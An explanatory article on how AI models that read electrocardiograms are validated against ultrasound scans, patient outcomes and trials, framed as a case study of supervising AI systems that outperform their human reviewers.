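# Validating AI judgments that humans cannot check directly: lessons from cardiology

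## How an AI reads more from an electrocardiogram than a doctor can

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a short recording of the heart's electrical activity, made with electrodes on the skin. Doctors have used it for more than a century and read it by eye, looking for known shapes and timings. Since 2019, researchers have trained neural networks to produce a diagnosis or a risk estimate from the same recording, a method called AI-ECG for short. Some of these networks detect things that cardiologists cannot find in the tracing, such as a weakly pumping heart, a rhythm disorder that was absent during the recording, or a raised risk of sudden death. Because cardiologists cannot tell whether such an output is right by looking it over, researchers have had to rely on ultrasound scans, later rhythm recordings, what happened to the patients and, in some cases, randomised trials. This is called outcome-based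 validation, which means judging an AI's output by what someone later measures or what later happens.

Cardiology's difficulty is a small, fairly clear example of a general problem. People mostly supervise AI systems by rating their outputs good or bad, and developers use those ratings both to train a system and to decide whether to trust it. This stops working once the system is better at the task than the people rating it, because they can no longer tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls this scalable oversight, "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs. It proposes experiments in which non-experts supervise a model and human experts check the result at the end, so that mistakes are found without "waiting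 for them to yield consequences in the outside world". No experts could check AI-ECG's readings in this way, so its developers had to rely on evidence from the outside world.

### What the recording contains

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse in a small group of cells in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The impulse spreads across both atria, which contract and push blood into the ventricles below. The impulse then spreads through the ventricles, which contract and push blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. This electrical activity creates small voltage differences on the skin, which electrodes record as an electrocardiogram. The P wave marks the activation of the atria, the QRS complex that of the ventricles, and the T wave the ventricles' electrical recovery.

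A standard recording uses ten electrodes, six on the chest and one on each limb, to derive twelve "leads", each a view of the heart's electrical activity along a different direction. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) explains that all twelve are projections of one electrical source, so they are not independent signals.

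Doctors read an electrocardiogram using criteria that earlier researchers tied to particular diseases. Irregularly spaced QRS complexes with no P waves mean atrial fibrillation. A raised stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, in a patient with the right symptoms, points to a heart attack. But often a disease doesn't distort the trace enough for a doctor to see, and the criteria miss it. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual criteria for a thickened left ventricle raise few false alarms but detect only 7% to 22% of cases.

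### Three conditions that are hard to see

Weak pumping is a mechanical fault, but an ECG records electrical activity, so doctors check the heart's pumping with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the chambers and valves moving. The scan measures the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. A normal value is 55% to 70%, and a value under 40% usually means heart failure or disease of the heart muscle, according to the American Heart Association's *Ejection Fraction Heart Failure Measurement*. Researchers set the cutoff for a low ejection fraction at 35%, 40% or 50%, so their results are not always comparable. Many people with a low ejection fraction learn of it only when symptoms appear. An echocardiogram would have found it earlier, but the scan takes too much equipment and skilled staff time to offer to everyone.

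Atrial fibrillation is an irregular, often intermittent rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors can reduce that risk with drugs that prevent clots, but only if they know the patient has the condition. An ECG usually shows it during an episode. Between episodes, a ten-second recording can look normal, and many patients feel nothing. Longer monitoring is slow to detect it. Attia, Harmon and colleagues, who include inventors of several of the best-known AI-ECG models, note in their review *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Electrocardiogram* that even implanted recorders find the arrhythmia within a year in fewer than 15% of patients with an unexplained stroke.

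Sudden cardiac death is an unexpected death with no obvious cause outside the heart, commonly defined as occurring within an hour of the first symptoms. The review *Sudden cardiac arrest* puts the number of arrests in the United States at over 356,000 a year and survival at around 10%. In almost half of the deaths, the collapse is the first sign of heart disease. About half of sudden cardiac deaths come from fast or chaotic rhythms in the ventricles, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death*, and an implanted defibrillator can stop these with a shock. Doctors still predict who will need one mainly from ejection fraction, which is a poor guide. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, cite earlier work showing that it misses most sudden cardiac deaths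 and that two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted on the basis of it never deliver a life-saving shock.

### Copying cardiologists, or going past them

Attia and colleagues separate two uses of AI on the ECG. The first automates what cardiologists already do. For example, researchers trained a network on ECGs from 250,767 patients to measure the QT interval, the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. They used cardiologists' measurements as the right answers for both training and scoring. A network like this can be quicker and more consistent than a person, and it can work where there is no cardiologist. But the scoring counts every disagreement with the cardiologist as the network's error. If anyone doubts the network's output, a second cardiologist can resolve the doubt by reading the same trace.

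The other use is to extract information that people can't. It needs a different source of right answers.

*Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography* (Khunte, Sangha and colleagues, 2023) explains in full how to train a model to detect low ejection fraction from an ECG. Khunte and colleagues started with 2.1 million ECGs from Yale-New Haven Hospital and kept those taken within 15 days of an echocardiogram, which left 385,601 pairs from 116,210 patients. Cardiologists had already recorded an ejection fraction from each echocardiogram during routine care. The researchers labeled each ECG with that number and counted anything under 40% as low. About 15% of the ECGs had a low label.

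The researchers then split the patients at random, using 85% for training and 5% for tuning, and holding back 10% for a final test. Splitting by patient rather than by recording matters because many patients had several ECGs, and a network trained on one of them might do well on another by recognizing the patient rather than the disease.

The network receives the trace as a series of voltages. Ten seconds at 500 samples a second gives 5,000 voltages per lead, or 60,000 for all twelve leads. Khunte and colleagues used only one lead because they had wearable devices in mind. A convolutional network slides small filters along the voltages. Each filter is a short pattern of weights that responds strongly wherever the trace has a matching shape. Each later layer applies filters to the responses of the layer before it, and the Yale model has seven layers. A final stage condenses the result into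 a single number between 0 and 1.

At first the network's output is useless. The training procedure compares it with the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Khunte and colleagues stopped training when performance on the tuning patients no longer improved. They also gave extra weight to errors on the minority of patients with a low ejection fraction, because otherwise a network can achieve a low total error by classifying nearly everyone as healthy.

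The last step is to choose a threshold, because the network outputs a score and a doctor needs a yes or a no. A lower threshold catches more patients but causes more false alarms. Khunte and colleagues chose the threshold that caught 90% of the low-ejection-fraction cases among the tuning patients. People have to choose that figure by judging how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary scan.

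Other conditions need other labels. For hidden atrial fibrillation, the Mayo Clinic group behind Attia and colleagues' review gave its network about a million ECGs, all showing a normal rhythm. Some came from patients who had atrial fibrillation on another occasion, the rest from patients with no record of it. For sudden death, Obermeyer and colleagues linked all the ECGs from one Swedish region between 2010 and 2016 to death certificates. An ECG counted as positive if the patient died within a year, of a cardiac or ill-defined cause, either outside hospital or in the first 24 hours of a stay. They took their threshold from past defibrillator trials, in which 4.9% of patients a year died suddenly in the typical control group. They flagged the largest group whose risk exceeded that figure even at the low end of the statistical uncertainty.

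None of these labels came from a person reading the ECG, so the network can do better than people who read ECGs. Training on ultrasound results rewards a network for using anything in the trace that correlates with a weak heart, even if nobody has ever noticed it, whereas training on cardiologists' readings would reward it for agreeing with cardiologists. Attia and colleagues argue that a named feature has to change a good deal before a doctor can call it abnormal, while a network can combine many slight changes across the whole recording.

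The labels still depend on people, since cardiologists interpreted the ultrasound scans and doctors filled in the death certificates. Random errors tend to average out over hundreds of thousands of examples, but the model learns systematic ones. Death certificates are the obvious concern. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that they may record a sudden death from a stroke or lung failure as cardiac, and a network trained on them could then flag people whom no defibrillator would save.

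Networks can tell a patient's sex from an ECG with high accuracy, which is good evidence that the trace contains more information than doctors get from it. But if the trace also reveals age, a network could improve its score on heart disease partly by recognizing older men rather than the disease itself. Chen and colleagues list more such shortcuts, including other illnesses, the make of the recording device and the habits of a particular hospital.

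Looking inside the network doesn't yet resolve this. Attia and colleagues describe methods that highlight the parts of a trace that contributed most to an output, but these explain one example at a time and do not reveal the general rule. Obermeyer and colleagues got further by using a second network to generate synthetic heartbeats of rising risk. These exposed a slurred shape in one lead that is easy to see once a reader knows where to look, so doctors sometimes miss a signal only because they don't know to look for it. The researchers still needed data on actual deaths to establish that the shape predicts anything.

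### Measuring how good it is

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Changing the threshold for flagging raises one and lowers the other.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. AI-ECG papers quote the AUC more than any other number, and it is useful for comparing models, but it only measures ranking, so it doesn't help a doctor interpret one patient's score of 0.7. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a worse measure because a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate if 1% of people have the disease.

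What a doctor with a flagged patient wants to know is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that turn out to have the condition. It depends heavily on who takes the test:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here is the share of tested people who have the condition. As an example, a hypothetical model with 86% sensitivity and specificity is used to test 10,000 people. Those percentages are close to the ones *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* gives for the Mayo Clinic's 2019 model for detecting low ejection fraction.

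| | 2% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 172 | 860 |
| People without the condition | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 1,372 | 1,260 |
| Everyone flagged | 1,544 | 2,120 |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 41% |

The model is identical in both columns. At 2% prevalence, eight out of nine alarms are false because so many of the people tested are healthy. A flagged person is still more than five times as likely as average to have the condition, and only about 1 in 300 of the unflagged have it. Whether this many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens next. An unneeded ultrasound takes some time and money, while an unneeded defibrillator means an operation. Because positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, a value from a study with a high share of sick patients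 is a poor guide to how the model will perform in a screening clinic. Lin and colleagues leave the measure out of their comparison of humans and AI because the test sets contained an artificially high share of cases.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a hundred patients a 10% risk each, about ten of them should have or develop the condition. A poorly calibrated model can still have an excellent AUC, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe an example from outside AI-ECG where poor calibration made a large practical difference. Two British formulas for ten-year cardiovascular risk had nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUC overestimated risk.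 With the usual cut-off of 20%, it would have selected 206 in every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the other formula.

A model's calibration also often worsens in new settings. A model developed in a hospital where the disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where it is rarer. Developers can correct for this by refitting the model on local data, but only if those data include patients' outcomes.

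### The ladder of evidence

All these measures are calculated as if the label were correct, and none shows that acting on the model's output helps patients. Researchers have investigated both issues using four kinds of evidence, each slower and more expensive to collect than the last.

The easiest way to validate a model's predictions is to compare them with a reference test, an established measurement such as an echocardiogram. Hospital archives already hold both ECGs and scans, but only for patients whom a doctor chose to scan. Khunte and colleagues acknowledge that these patients differ from the healthy-seeming people whom a screening programme would test. Results from a single archive can overstate a model's performance in other ways too. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a systematic review of 108 studies up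 to May 2026, found that studies on benchmark datasets commonly reported high performance, while larger clinical cohorts and tests on outside data generally gave more moderate and more believable figures.

Some predictions can't be checked against another test when they are made. For example, no scan can confirm that a patient will die suddenly eight months later. Researchers check such predictions by running the model on old ECGs and looking in the patients' records for what happened afterwards. They can use the same method to reassess apparent mistakes, since a patient with a positive AI-ECG and a normal ultrasound may develop the disease later.

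Prospective testing uses new patients instead of archived records. Researchers run the model on people as they come in, or invite those it flags for a further test, so they learn about patients no doctor would otherwise have examined.

A randomised trial assigns clinicians or patients by chance to either the AI's output or usual care. This is the most direct way to find out whether the output changes anything, but the meaning of the result depends heavily on whether the trial measures diagnoses, speed of treatment or deaths, which are very different outcomes.

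Some uses of AI-ECG have been tested further than others. In a qualitative review of 77 publications, Chen and colleagues consider detecting major heart attacks and screening for low ejection fraction the most advanced, with prospective or randomised studies showing faster care or more diagnoses. They place predicting hidden or future atrial fibrillation mainly at the validation stage, and they find limited evidence on patient outcomes across the whole field. For sudden death, Obermeyer and colleagues call a randomised trial crucial because many promising earlier predictors failed to identify patients who benefit from a defibrillator.

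## Comparing the AI with heart ultrasound and with cardiologists

In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published a network that detects a weakly pumping heart from a 12-lead ECG. They trained it on recordings and echocardiograms from 44,959 patients, counting an ejection fraction of 35% or less as low. They tested it on 52,870 other patients whose scans were already in the clinic's archive. The network flagged 86.3% of the patients with a low ejection fraction and left 85.7% of the others unflagged, and its AUC was 0.93. Earlier methods based on features that doctors can see did much worse. Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, cite a score built from six visible findings that raised few false alarms but caught only 44% of patients with a low ejection fraction.

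All of these patients came through the same clinic, with its own machines and mix of illnesses, so it was unclear how well the network would work elsewhere.

### The same model in other places

Attia and colleagues ran the network, without retraining it, on ECGs from 4,277 adults aged 35 to 69 in two Russian cities, who were sampled from the general population rather than referred by doctors for a scan. Only 26 of them (0.6%) had a low ejection fraction, compared with 7.8% at Mayo. The AUC fell to 0.82, which is still useful, but at the threshold chosen at Mayo, the network caught 7 of the 26 cases. Its accuracy was 97.0%, lower than the 99.4% it would have scored by flagging nobody.

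Lowering the threshold from 0.256 to 0.0163 recovered most of the missed cases, bringing the total caught to 22 of 26. But the network then flagged 36% of everyone tested, and only 1.4% of those flagged had the condition. The researchers picked this threshold using the same 26 cases, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new people. They were not certain why the network did worse in Russia, where the ECG machines filtered the signal differently and the people were younger and healthier than Mayo's patients.

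Mayo licensed the algorithm to the company Anumana, which turned it into a medical device and moved the cutoff to 40% to match treatment guidelines. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested this version on patients from four US health systems outside Mayo. They fixed the software and its threshold beforehand and required both sensitivity and specificity to exceed 80%, even at the low end of the statistical uncertainty. The device met this requirement. Among 13,960 patients, it had a sensitivity of 84.5%, a specificity of 83.6% and an AUC of 0.92, with no significant difference between the sites.

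| | Mayo Clinic, 2019 | Russian cities, Mayo threshold | Russian cities, lowered threshold | Four US sites, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction counted as low | 35% or less | 35% or less | 35% or less | 40% or less |
| Patients with the condition | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 7.9% |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 26.9% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
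| Positive predictive value | about 34% (calculated from the rows above) | 5.9% | 1.4% | 30.5% |

The US figures leave out 2,040 of the 16,000 recordings the hospitals supplied, because the software gave no result for them. A filter setting on the hospital's ECG machine caused 1,719 of these failures. If every missing result counts as a wrong answer, sensitivity drops to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. This count is harsh, since a hospital would notice a missing result and could order a scan. Still, a hospital whose machines use that setting would get little from the device. Carter and colleagues also left out patients with pacemakers, and found that the device did worse in people with a history of heart failure or a heart attack.

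Anumana paid for this study, and several of its authors helped invent the algorithm or have financial ties to the company. But Mayo held the data, and the company took no part in the analysis. Other groups have reported similar results. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, pooled five external tests of models for low ejection fraction, including this one. The pooled sensitivity was 86% and the pooled specificity was 79%.

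### EchoNext

A newer model, EchoNext, screens for structural heart disease in general, meaning disease of the heart's muscle, valves or chambers. Pierre Elias's team at the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian and Columbia University published it in *Nature* in July 2025. According to a trade-press account, AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025), the team collected 1,245,273 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,318 patients. They trained the network on about 797,000 of the pairs and kept the remaining patients for tuning and a final test. The network's inputs are the ECG voltages and seven ordinary values, including the patient's age, sex and heart rate.

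EchoNext gives a separate score for each of eleven findings. These include weak pumping by either ventricle, a thickened left ventricular wall, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, a narrowed aortic valve, a leak in any of the four valves, and fluid around the heart. A twelfth score estimates the chance that the patient has at least one of them. The AUC for this combined score was 0.852 in patients from the team's own hospitals and between 0.78 and 0.80 in other health systems. The AUC differs widely between individual findings. AJMC reports 0.91 for a weak right ventricle and 0.90 for a weak left one, but only 0.77 for a thickened wall and 0.78 for a leaking aortic valve.

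The team also released EchoNext-Mini, a smaller version that anyone can test. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 45,878 patients from a Boston hospital. The AUC was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the model's own test data. But the probabilities for individual findings were far too high. For fluid around the heart, the model gave an average probability of 39%, but only 0.6% of the patients had it. The probabilities were also too high on the model's own test data, so the change of hospital did not cause the problem. Otabor and colleagues removed most of the error by shifting each score according to how common the finding was in the training data. Without that correction, a doctor can use the scores for individual findings to rank patients but should not read them as risks.

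Ranking patients is still useful when scans are scarce. If the Boston hospital could have scanned only a tenth of these patients, and had picked those with the highest combined scores, 90% of the scans would have found disease, compared with 47% if patients were picked at random. The real gain would be smaller, because doctors don't pick patients at random.

### Cardiologists with and without the AI

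Elias's team compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists, who judged from ECGs whether patients had structural heart disease. The cardiologists did half of the 3,200 reviews unaided and the other half with EchoNext's output also in view. They scored 64% unaided and 69% with the output, while EchoNext alone scored 77%.

The more detailed figures in AJMC show that the 77% is EchoNext's overall accuracy, but NewYork-Presbyterian describes it as the share of structural heart problems that EchoNext identified, which would make it a sensitivity. EchoNext had an accuracy of 77.3%, a sensitivity of 72.6% and a specificity of 80.7%. The cardiologists who saw its output had an accuracy of 69.2%, a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 72.4%.

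The two sets of figures are consistent only if about 42% of the ECGs came from patients with disease. Someone who answered "no disease" every time would therefore have scored about 58%, and the unaided cardiologists did only slightly better. That doesn't mean they were bad at their jobs, because the study asked them to do something they had never learned to do. Elias says medical schools teach doctors that an ECG can't show structural heart disease.

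More surprisingly, accuracy was eight points lower when cardiologists who had seen EchoNext's output gave the final answer than when EchoNext did. In 1,000 such reviews, EchoNext alone would miss about 115 patients with disease and raise about 112 false alarms, while the cardiologists would miss about 148 and raise about 160. Both kinds of error rose, so the cardiologists were not simply more or less cautious than EchoNext, which would have raised one kind and lowered the other.

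A little arithmetic shows what must have happened. If EchoNext's output is a yes or a no, a cardiologist can only change its accuracy by overriding it, and each override either corrects an error or creates one. So:

change in accuracy = share of outputs overridden × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

Cardiologists using EchoNext were less accurate than EchoNext alone, so fewer than half of their overrides can have been right. If they overrode one output in five, for example, only about 30% of those overrides would have been right. The cardiologists were still more accurate with EchoNext than without it, because they accepted many of its answers.

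This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to make an AI system safe, because reviewers need to be able to recognise the system's mistakes. Here the reviewers saw the same trace as the network but were less able to interpret it, so their disagreement was poor evidence of a mistake. A doctor in a clinic could add more, because they may know things that are not in the trace, such as the patient's symptoms or the result of last year's scan. It would make sense for doctors to check those things and whether the recording is usable, and to leave the pattern reading to the network. EchoNext alone was still wrong in more than one answer in five, so removing the cardiologist would hardly make it safe to act on its output without a scan.

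The study is too small and too artificial to settle how far this applies elsewhere. AJMC gives a 95% confidence interval of 66.9% to 71.4% for the cardiologists who saw the output. That is almost exactly the interval that 1,600 independent answers would give, but these answers came from 13 people, at roughly 120 each. The interval therefore seems not to account for the possibility that these cardiologists were unusually good or bad at using EchoNext. The study also cannot show whether they would have learned when to trust it after some months of seeing its outputs next to the scans that followed. The gap between 69% and 77% is probably too large to be explained by chance in the choice of ECGs, but it could be much smaller with experienced users, or with doctors who had the patient in front of them.

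### What the FDA clearance rested on

On June 8, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared EchoNext for sale. Clearance is a lower bar than many people assume. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency found EchoNext "substantially equivalent" to Viz HCM, software already on the market that looks for a single disease of the heart muscle in the same kind of ECG.

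The company behind EchoNext had to submit evidence of its accuracy, and Innolitics' *EchoNext* (2026) reproduces the company's summary. The evidence came from 102,219 patients in four US and Canadian health systems who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other. The company describes these patients as "prospectively enrolled" in one place but calls the study retrospective elsewhere, and doctors had ordered the tests as part of ordinary care. About 35% of the patients had structural heart disease. EchoNext flagged 73.7% of them and did not flag 75.2% of those without it. Of the patients it flagged, 61.6% had the disease, as did about 15% of those it did not flag. The FDA's terms of use therefore instruct doctors not to treat a negative result as ruling out disease.

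EchoNext met every target that the company had set in advance. Some of those targets can't have been demanding, because the software found only 54.9% of the narrowed aortic valves and 48.2% of the severely thickened left ventricles. The company also estimated that the positive predictive value for leaking valves would fall from 42% in the study to 16% in a population where the condition is rarer, affecting one person in twenty.

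This evidence does not include the comparison with cardiologists or any measure of whether patients did better. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* presents the clearance alongside that comparison, so readers could easily think the clearance rested on it. The hospital group also has a stake in the product, because Elias founded the company that sells it and NewYork-Presbyterian helped fund the company's $8.5 million financing round.

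### Imperial College's results

In August 2026, researchers from Imperial College London presented another model at a cardiology congress in Munich. The Next Web's *An AI reads an ECG in two seconds* reports that, in a test on 67,000 patients in the United States, the model found at best 81% of those with heart failure and 90% of those with valve disease. One of the researchers called it "superhuman AI". The group trained its models on 1.6 million Brazilian ECGs linked to patient records, along with several million more from the United States.

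These numbers are hard to evaluate because they are the best results in a range and The Next Web gives no false-alarm rate. A model can find 90% of valve disease by flagging nearly everyone. The Imperial model has not yet gone through regulatory approval, and the study did not test whether using it leads to earlier treatment or better health. The researchers want to use it to decide who should have an ultrasound first, because patients in Britain can wait several months for one.

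### When the ultrasound is wrong

Echocardiograms have errors of their own, but all of these studies treat them as correct, so every disagreement counts against the AI. The Russian study had two ejection fractions for each scan, calculated with different standard formulas. Attia and colleagues found that the two sets of results agreed poorly, with one explaining only about 30% of the variation in the other. They kept the formula that most experts trust more. Carter and colleagues also used that formula, but they took the numbers from routine reports without having the scans measured again.

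Random errors in the ultrasound make an AI look worse than it is, and when a disease is uncommon the effect can be large. Suppose that 80 out of 1,000 patients have a weak heart, and that the ultrasound is wrong for 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. It will label 122 patients as having a weak heart, of whom 76 do and 46 don't. A perfect AI would flag only 76 of those 122, so its measured sensitivity would be 62%.

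The errors probably cluster around the cutoff, where a small difference in measurement moves a patient from one group to the other. In the study by Carter and colleagues, of the roughly 2,100 patients whom the software flagged wrongly by this cutoff, about 470 had an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%, which is below what the researchers count as normal. About three-quarters of the cases it missed were between 30% and 40%. Some of these patients may have been on the wrong side of the cutoff only because of how someone measured the scan that day. A few disagreements may also be early warnings, since patients whom the 2019 model flagged despite a normal scan were more likely than others to develop a weak heart later.

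Consistent errors have the opposite effect. If an ultrasound laboratory regularly misses a certain kind of valve leak, a network trained on its reports will be marked correct when it misses the leak too. Missing information can have a similar effect. Otabor and colleagues followed EchoNext's rule that a blank field in the ultrasound report means no disease. For fluid around the heart, most fields were blank, and when the researchers counted only the completed ones, the AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.680. They think the true value lies between the two.

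Otabor and colleagues accepted scans up to a year after the ECG. Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, object that a scan many months later may show disease that was not there when the ECG was taken. The objection applies to a minority of the patients, because half had their scan within two days and about three-quarters within 15 days.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

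Agreement with the ultrasound also can't show how the network reached its answer. In shortcut learning, a model gets good results by using something that merely tends to accompany the disease. Suppose a hospital's intensive care unit uses a different make of ECG machine from its outpatient clinic. Patients in intensive care have weaker hearts on average, so a network could improve its score by recognising the machine. Testing it on patients from the same hospital who were left out of training would not reveal this, because the same machines recorded their ECGs.

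Testing at other hospitals can expose it. In *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022) trained the same network design separately at four hospitals, three in the United States and one in Japan, and then tested each model at the other three. The models from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and Keio University Hospital in Tokyo performed about equally well at their own hospitals, with AUCs of 0.913 and 0.914. At the other hospitals, the Boston model's AUC stayed between 0.905 and 0.915, while the Keio model's fell to between 0.849 and 0.877. When the researchers set both models to catch 80% of the cases at a third hospital, 41% of the Boston model's positive results were correct, compared with 27% of the Keio model's.

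The Boston model did as well at Keio as Keio's own model did, so Japanese patients were not simply harder to read. The Keio model must have either learned something that worked only at Keio or failed to learn something that works everywhere. Yagi and colleagues could not find out which. They suspected differences in how manufacturers' machines process the signal, but could not test this because no hospital in the study had machines from several manufacturers. The failure to transfer is well documented, but a shortcut may or may not have caused it.

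Some shortcuts, such as recognising a patient's age, would still work at another hospital, because older people have more heart disease everywhere. EchoNext-Mini receives age as an input, and in the Boston test its AUC was 0.790 across all patients, but 0.773 among those under 65, 0.751 among those aged 65 to 79, and 0.732 among those aged 80 or over. The overall figure is higher than the figure for any age group, so some of the model's success must come from telling older patients from younger ones, which a doctor can do without an ECG. But most of its ability to rank patients remains within each age group, so it is doing more than guessing from age.

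Researchers can look for shortcuts directly with a saliency map, which colours the parts of the ECG that most influenced the output. They commonly make the map by calculating how much the output would change if each voltage in the recording changed slightly. The map can expose crude shortcuts. If the colour falls on a burst of electrical noise or on the edge of the recording, the network is probably responding to something other than the heart.

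But a saliency map shows only which part of the trace the network is sensitive to, not which feature of that part. Suppose the map highlights the QRS complex. A cardiologist might find this reassuring, because a damaged ventricle can change the shape of the QRS complex. But a machine's filter also changes its shape by smoothing the sharpest parts of the signal, and the map could look the same whether the network was responding to the damage or to the filter. The medical explanation would come from the cardiologist, who could easily find a plausible one for almost any part of a heartbeat.

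Some researchers would rather build models that people can inspect from the start. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, criticise existing networks as black boxes and propose a framework built on explicit predictors. That could make a shortcut easier to spot, because a person can check whether there is a medical reason to include each predictor. Researchers would still need to test whether the predictors work in new places.

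Those tests need to include the kind of patients doctors intend to use the model on. In the four-site US study, 24% of the patients had already been diagnosed with heart failure, but a screening test would be most useful for people who haven't been. Researchers have begun to study less typical groups. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* tested two commercial models for low ejection fraction on 1,820 pregnant women and new mothers in the United States, Nigeria, Israel and Pakistan. The better model ranked patients well in every region, but the share of cases it detected varied from site to site, so a hospital would need to check the model's threshold on local patients before relying on it.

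## Checking predictions against later illness and death

The 2019 Mayo Clinic network flagged some patients whose ultrasound scans were normal, and these counted as false alarms. Those patients later developed a low ejection fraction at about four times the rate of unflagged patients with normal scans, so at least some of the apparent false alarms were early detections.

Two other early studies relied on patients' records from the start. In *The Lancet* in 2019, the same group reported how well its network could identify patients with atrial fibrillation from ECGs that showed a normal rhythm. The group used each patient's other recordings to check the network's answers. Among 36,280 test patients, 8.4% of whom had atrial fibrillation on record, the AUC was 0.87, and sensitivity and specificity were both between 79% and 80%. In 2020, Raghunath and colleagues at Geisinger, a health system in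 Pennsylvania, trained a network to predict whether a patient would die of any cause within a year. The AUC was 0.88 across all test patients and still about 0.85 among those whose ECG a doctor had read as normal. Part of this accuracy probably comes from recognising older patients.

Death is a hard outcome, meaning an event that matters in itself and leaves little room for interpretation. But a doctor who is warned only that a patient may die doesn't know what to do. Predicting a particular kind of death that doctors can prevent is more useful, but harder to check, because someone has to decide what the patient died of.

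### False alarms and early ones

Heart muscle disease usually develops over years. If the electrical changes begin before the pumping drops below the cutoff, a network that has learned those changes will flag patients whose scans are still normal. The scan correctly measures the heart's pumping that day, but the network has still detected a real disease. With atrial fibrillation, the label itself may be wrong, because a patient can have episodes that nobody records. The Mayo figures imply that about three-quarters of the flagged patients had no atrial fibrillation on record. Some of them probably had it anyway, but finding out how many requires further monitoring, which researchers later tried.

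The same reasoning can excuse real errors. Suppose that 2% of unflagged patients develop a weak heart over some period, compared with 8% of patients whom the network flagged despite a normal scan. Then 8 in 100 of the apparent false alarms were early detections and the other 92 were errors. The fourfold difference is good evidence that the network responds to something connected with the disease, but it doesn't justify treating any particular false alarm as a diagnosis.

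Patients flagged by a network that had only learned to recognise older men would still have a higher rate of later illness, so researchers need to compare flagged patients with unflagged ones of the same age and sex, and preferably with similar illnesses. They also need to consider who gets a second scan, since doctors find more disease in the patients they examine more often. In studies of old records, at least, the network's output can't have prompted doctors to look harder, because they never saw it.

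A prediction that a patient will fall ill cannot be proved wrong if it has no deadline, because the illness could still develop. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the outcome and the follow-up period before they look at the results. If they count later illness as a correct prediction when the network flagged a healthy patient, they must also count it as an error when the network cleared the patient.

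### Sudden death in Sweden

In a study of sudden cardiac death published in *Nature* in June 2026, Obermeyer and colleagues set a one-year deadline for their predictions. Their Swedish data, from the region of Halland, included about 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 patients. The network was an ordinary one with 64 layers. In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer says there is "nothing interesting about it" and that the study stands out for its data.

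Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk for Sudden Cardiac* (2026) gives the main published results, from 119,541 ECGs of 35,885 patients under 80. The model's AUC for sudden cardiac death was 0.872. The model put 2.2% of the sample in its high-risk group, and 7.0% of that group died suddenly within a year. Patients with a low ejection fraction, whom doctors would already consider for a defibrillator, made up 1.9% of the sample, and 4.6% of them died suddenly.

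The team set its threshold to exceed the 4.9% from the defibrillator trials, so the higher figure of 7.0% is expected. The finding is that a group this large exists and that doctors had mostly not identified it.

*Nature* also published the referees' reports and the team's replies, under the manuscript's earlier title, *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*. These documents contain many details that the news coverage left out. Their figures come from an earlier version of the model, so they differ somewhat from the published ones.

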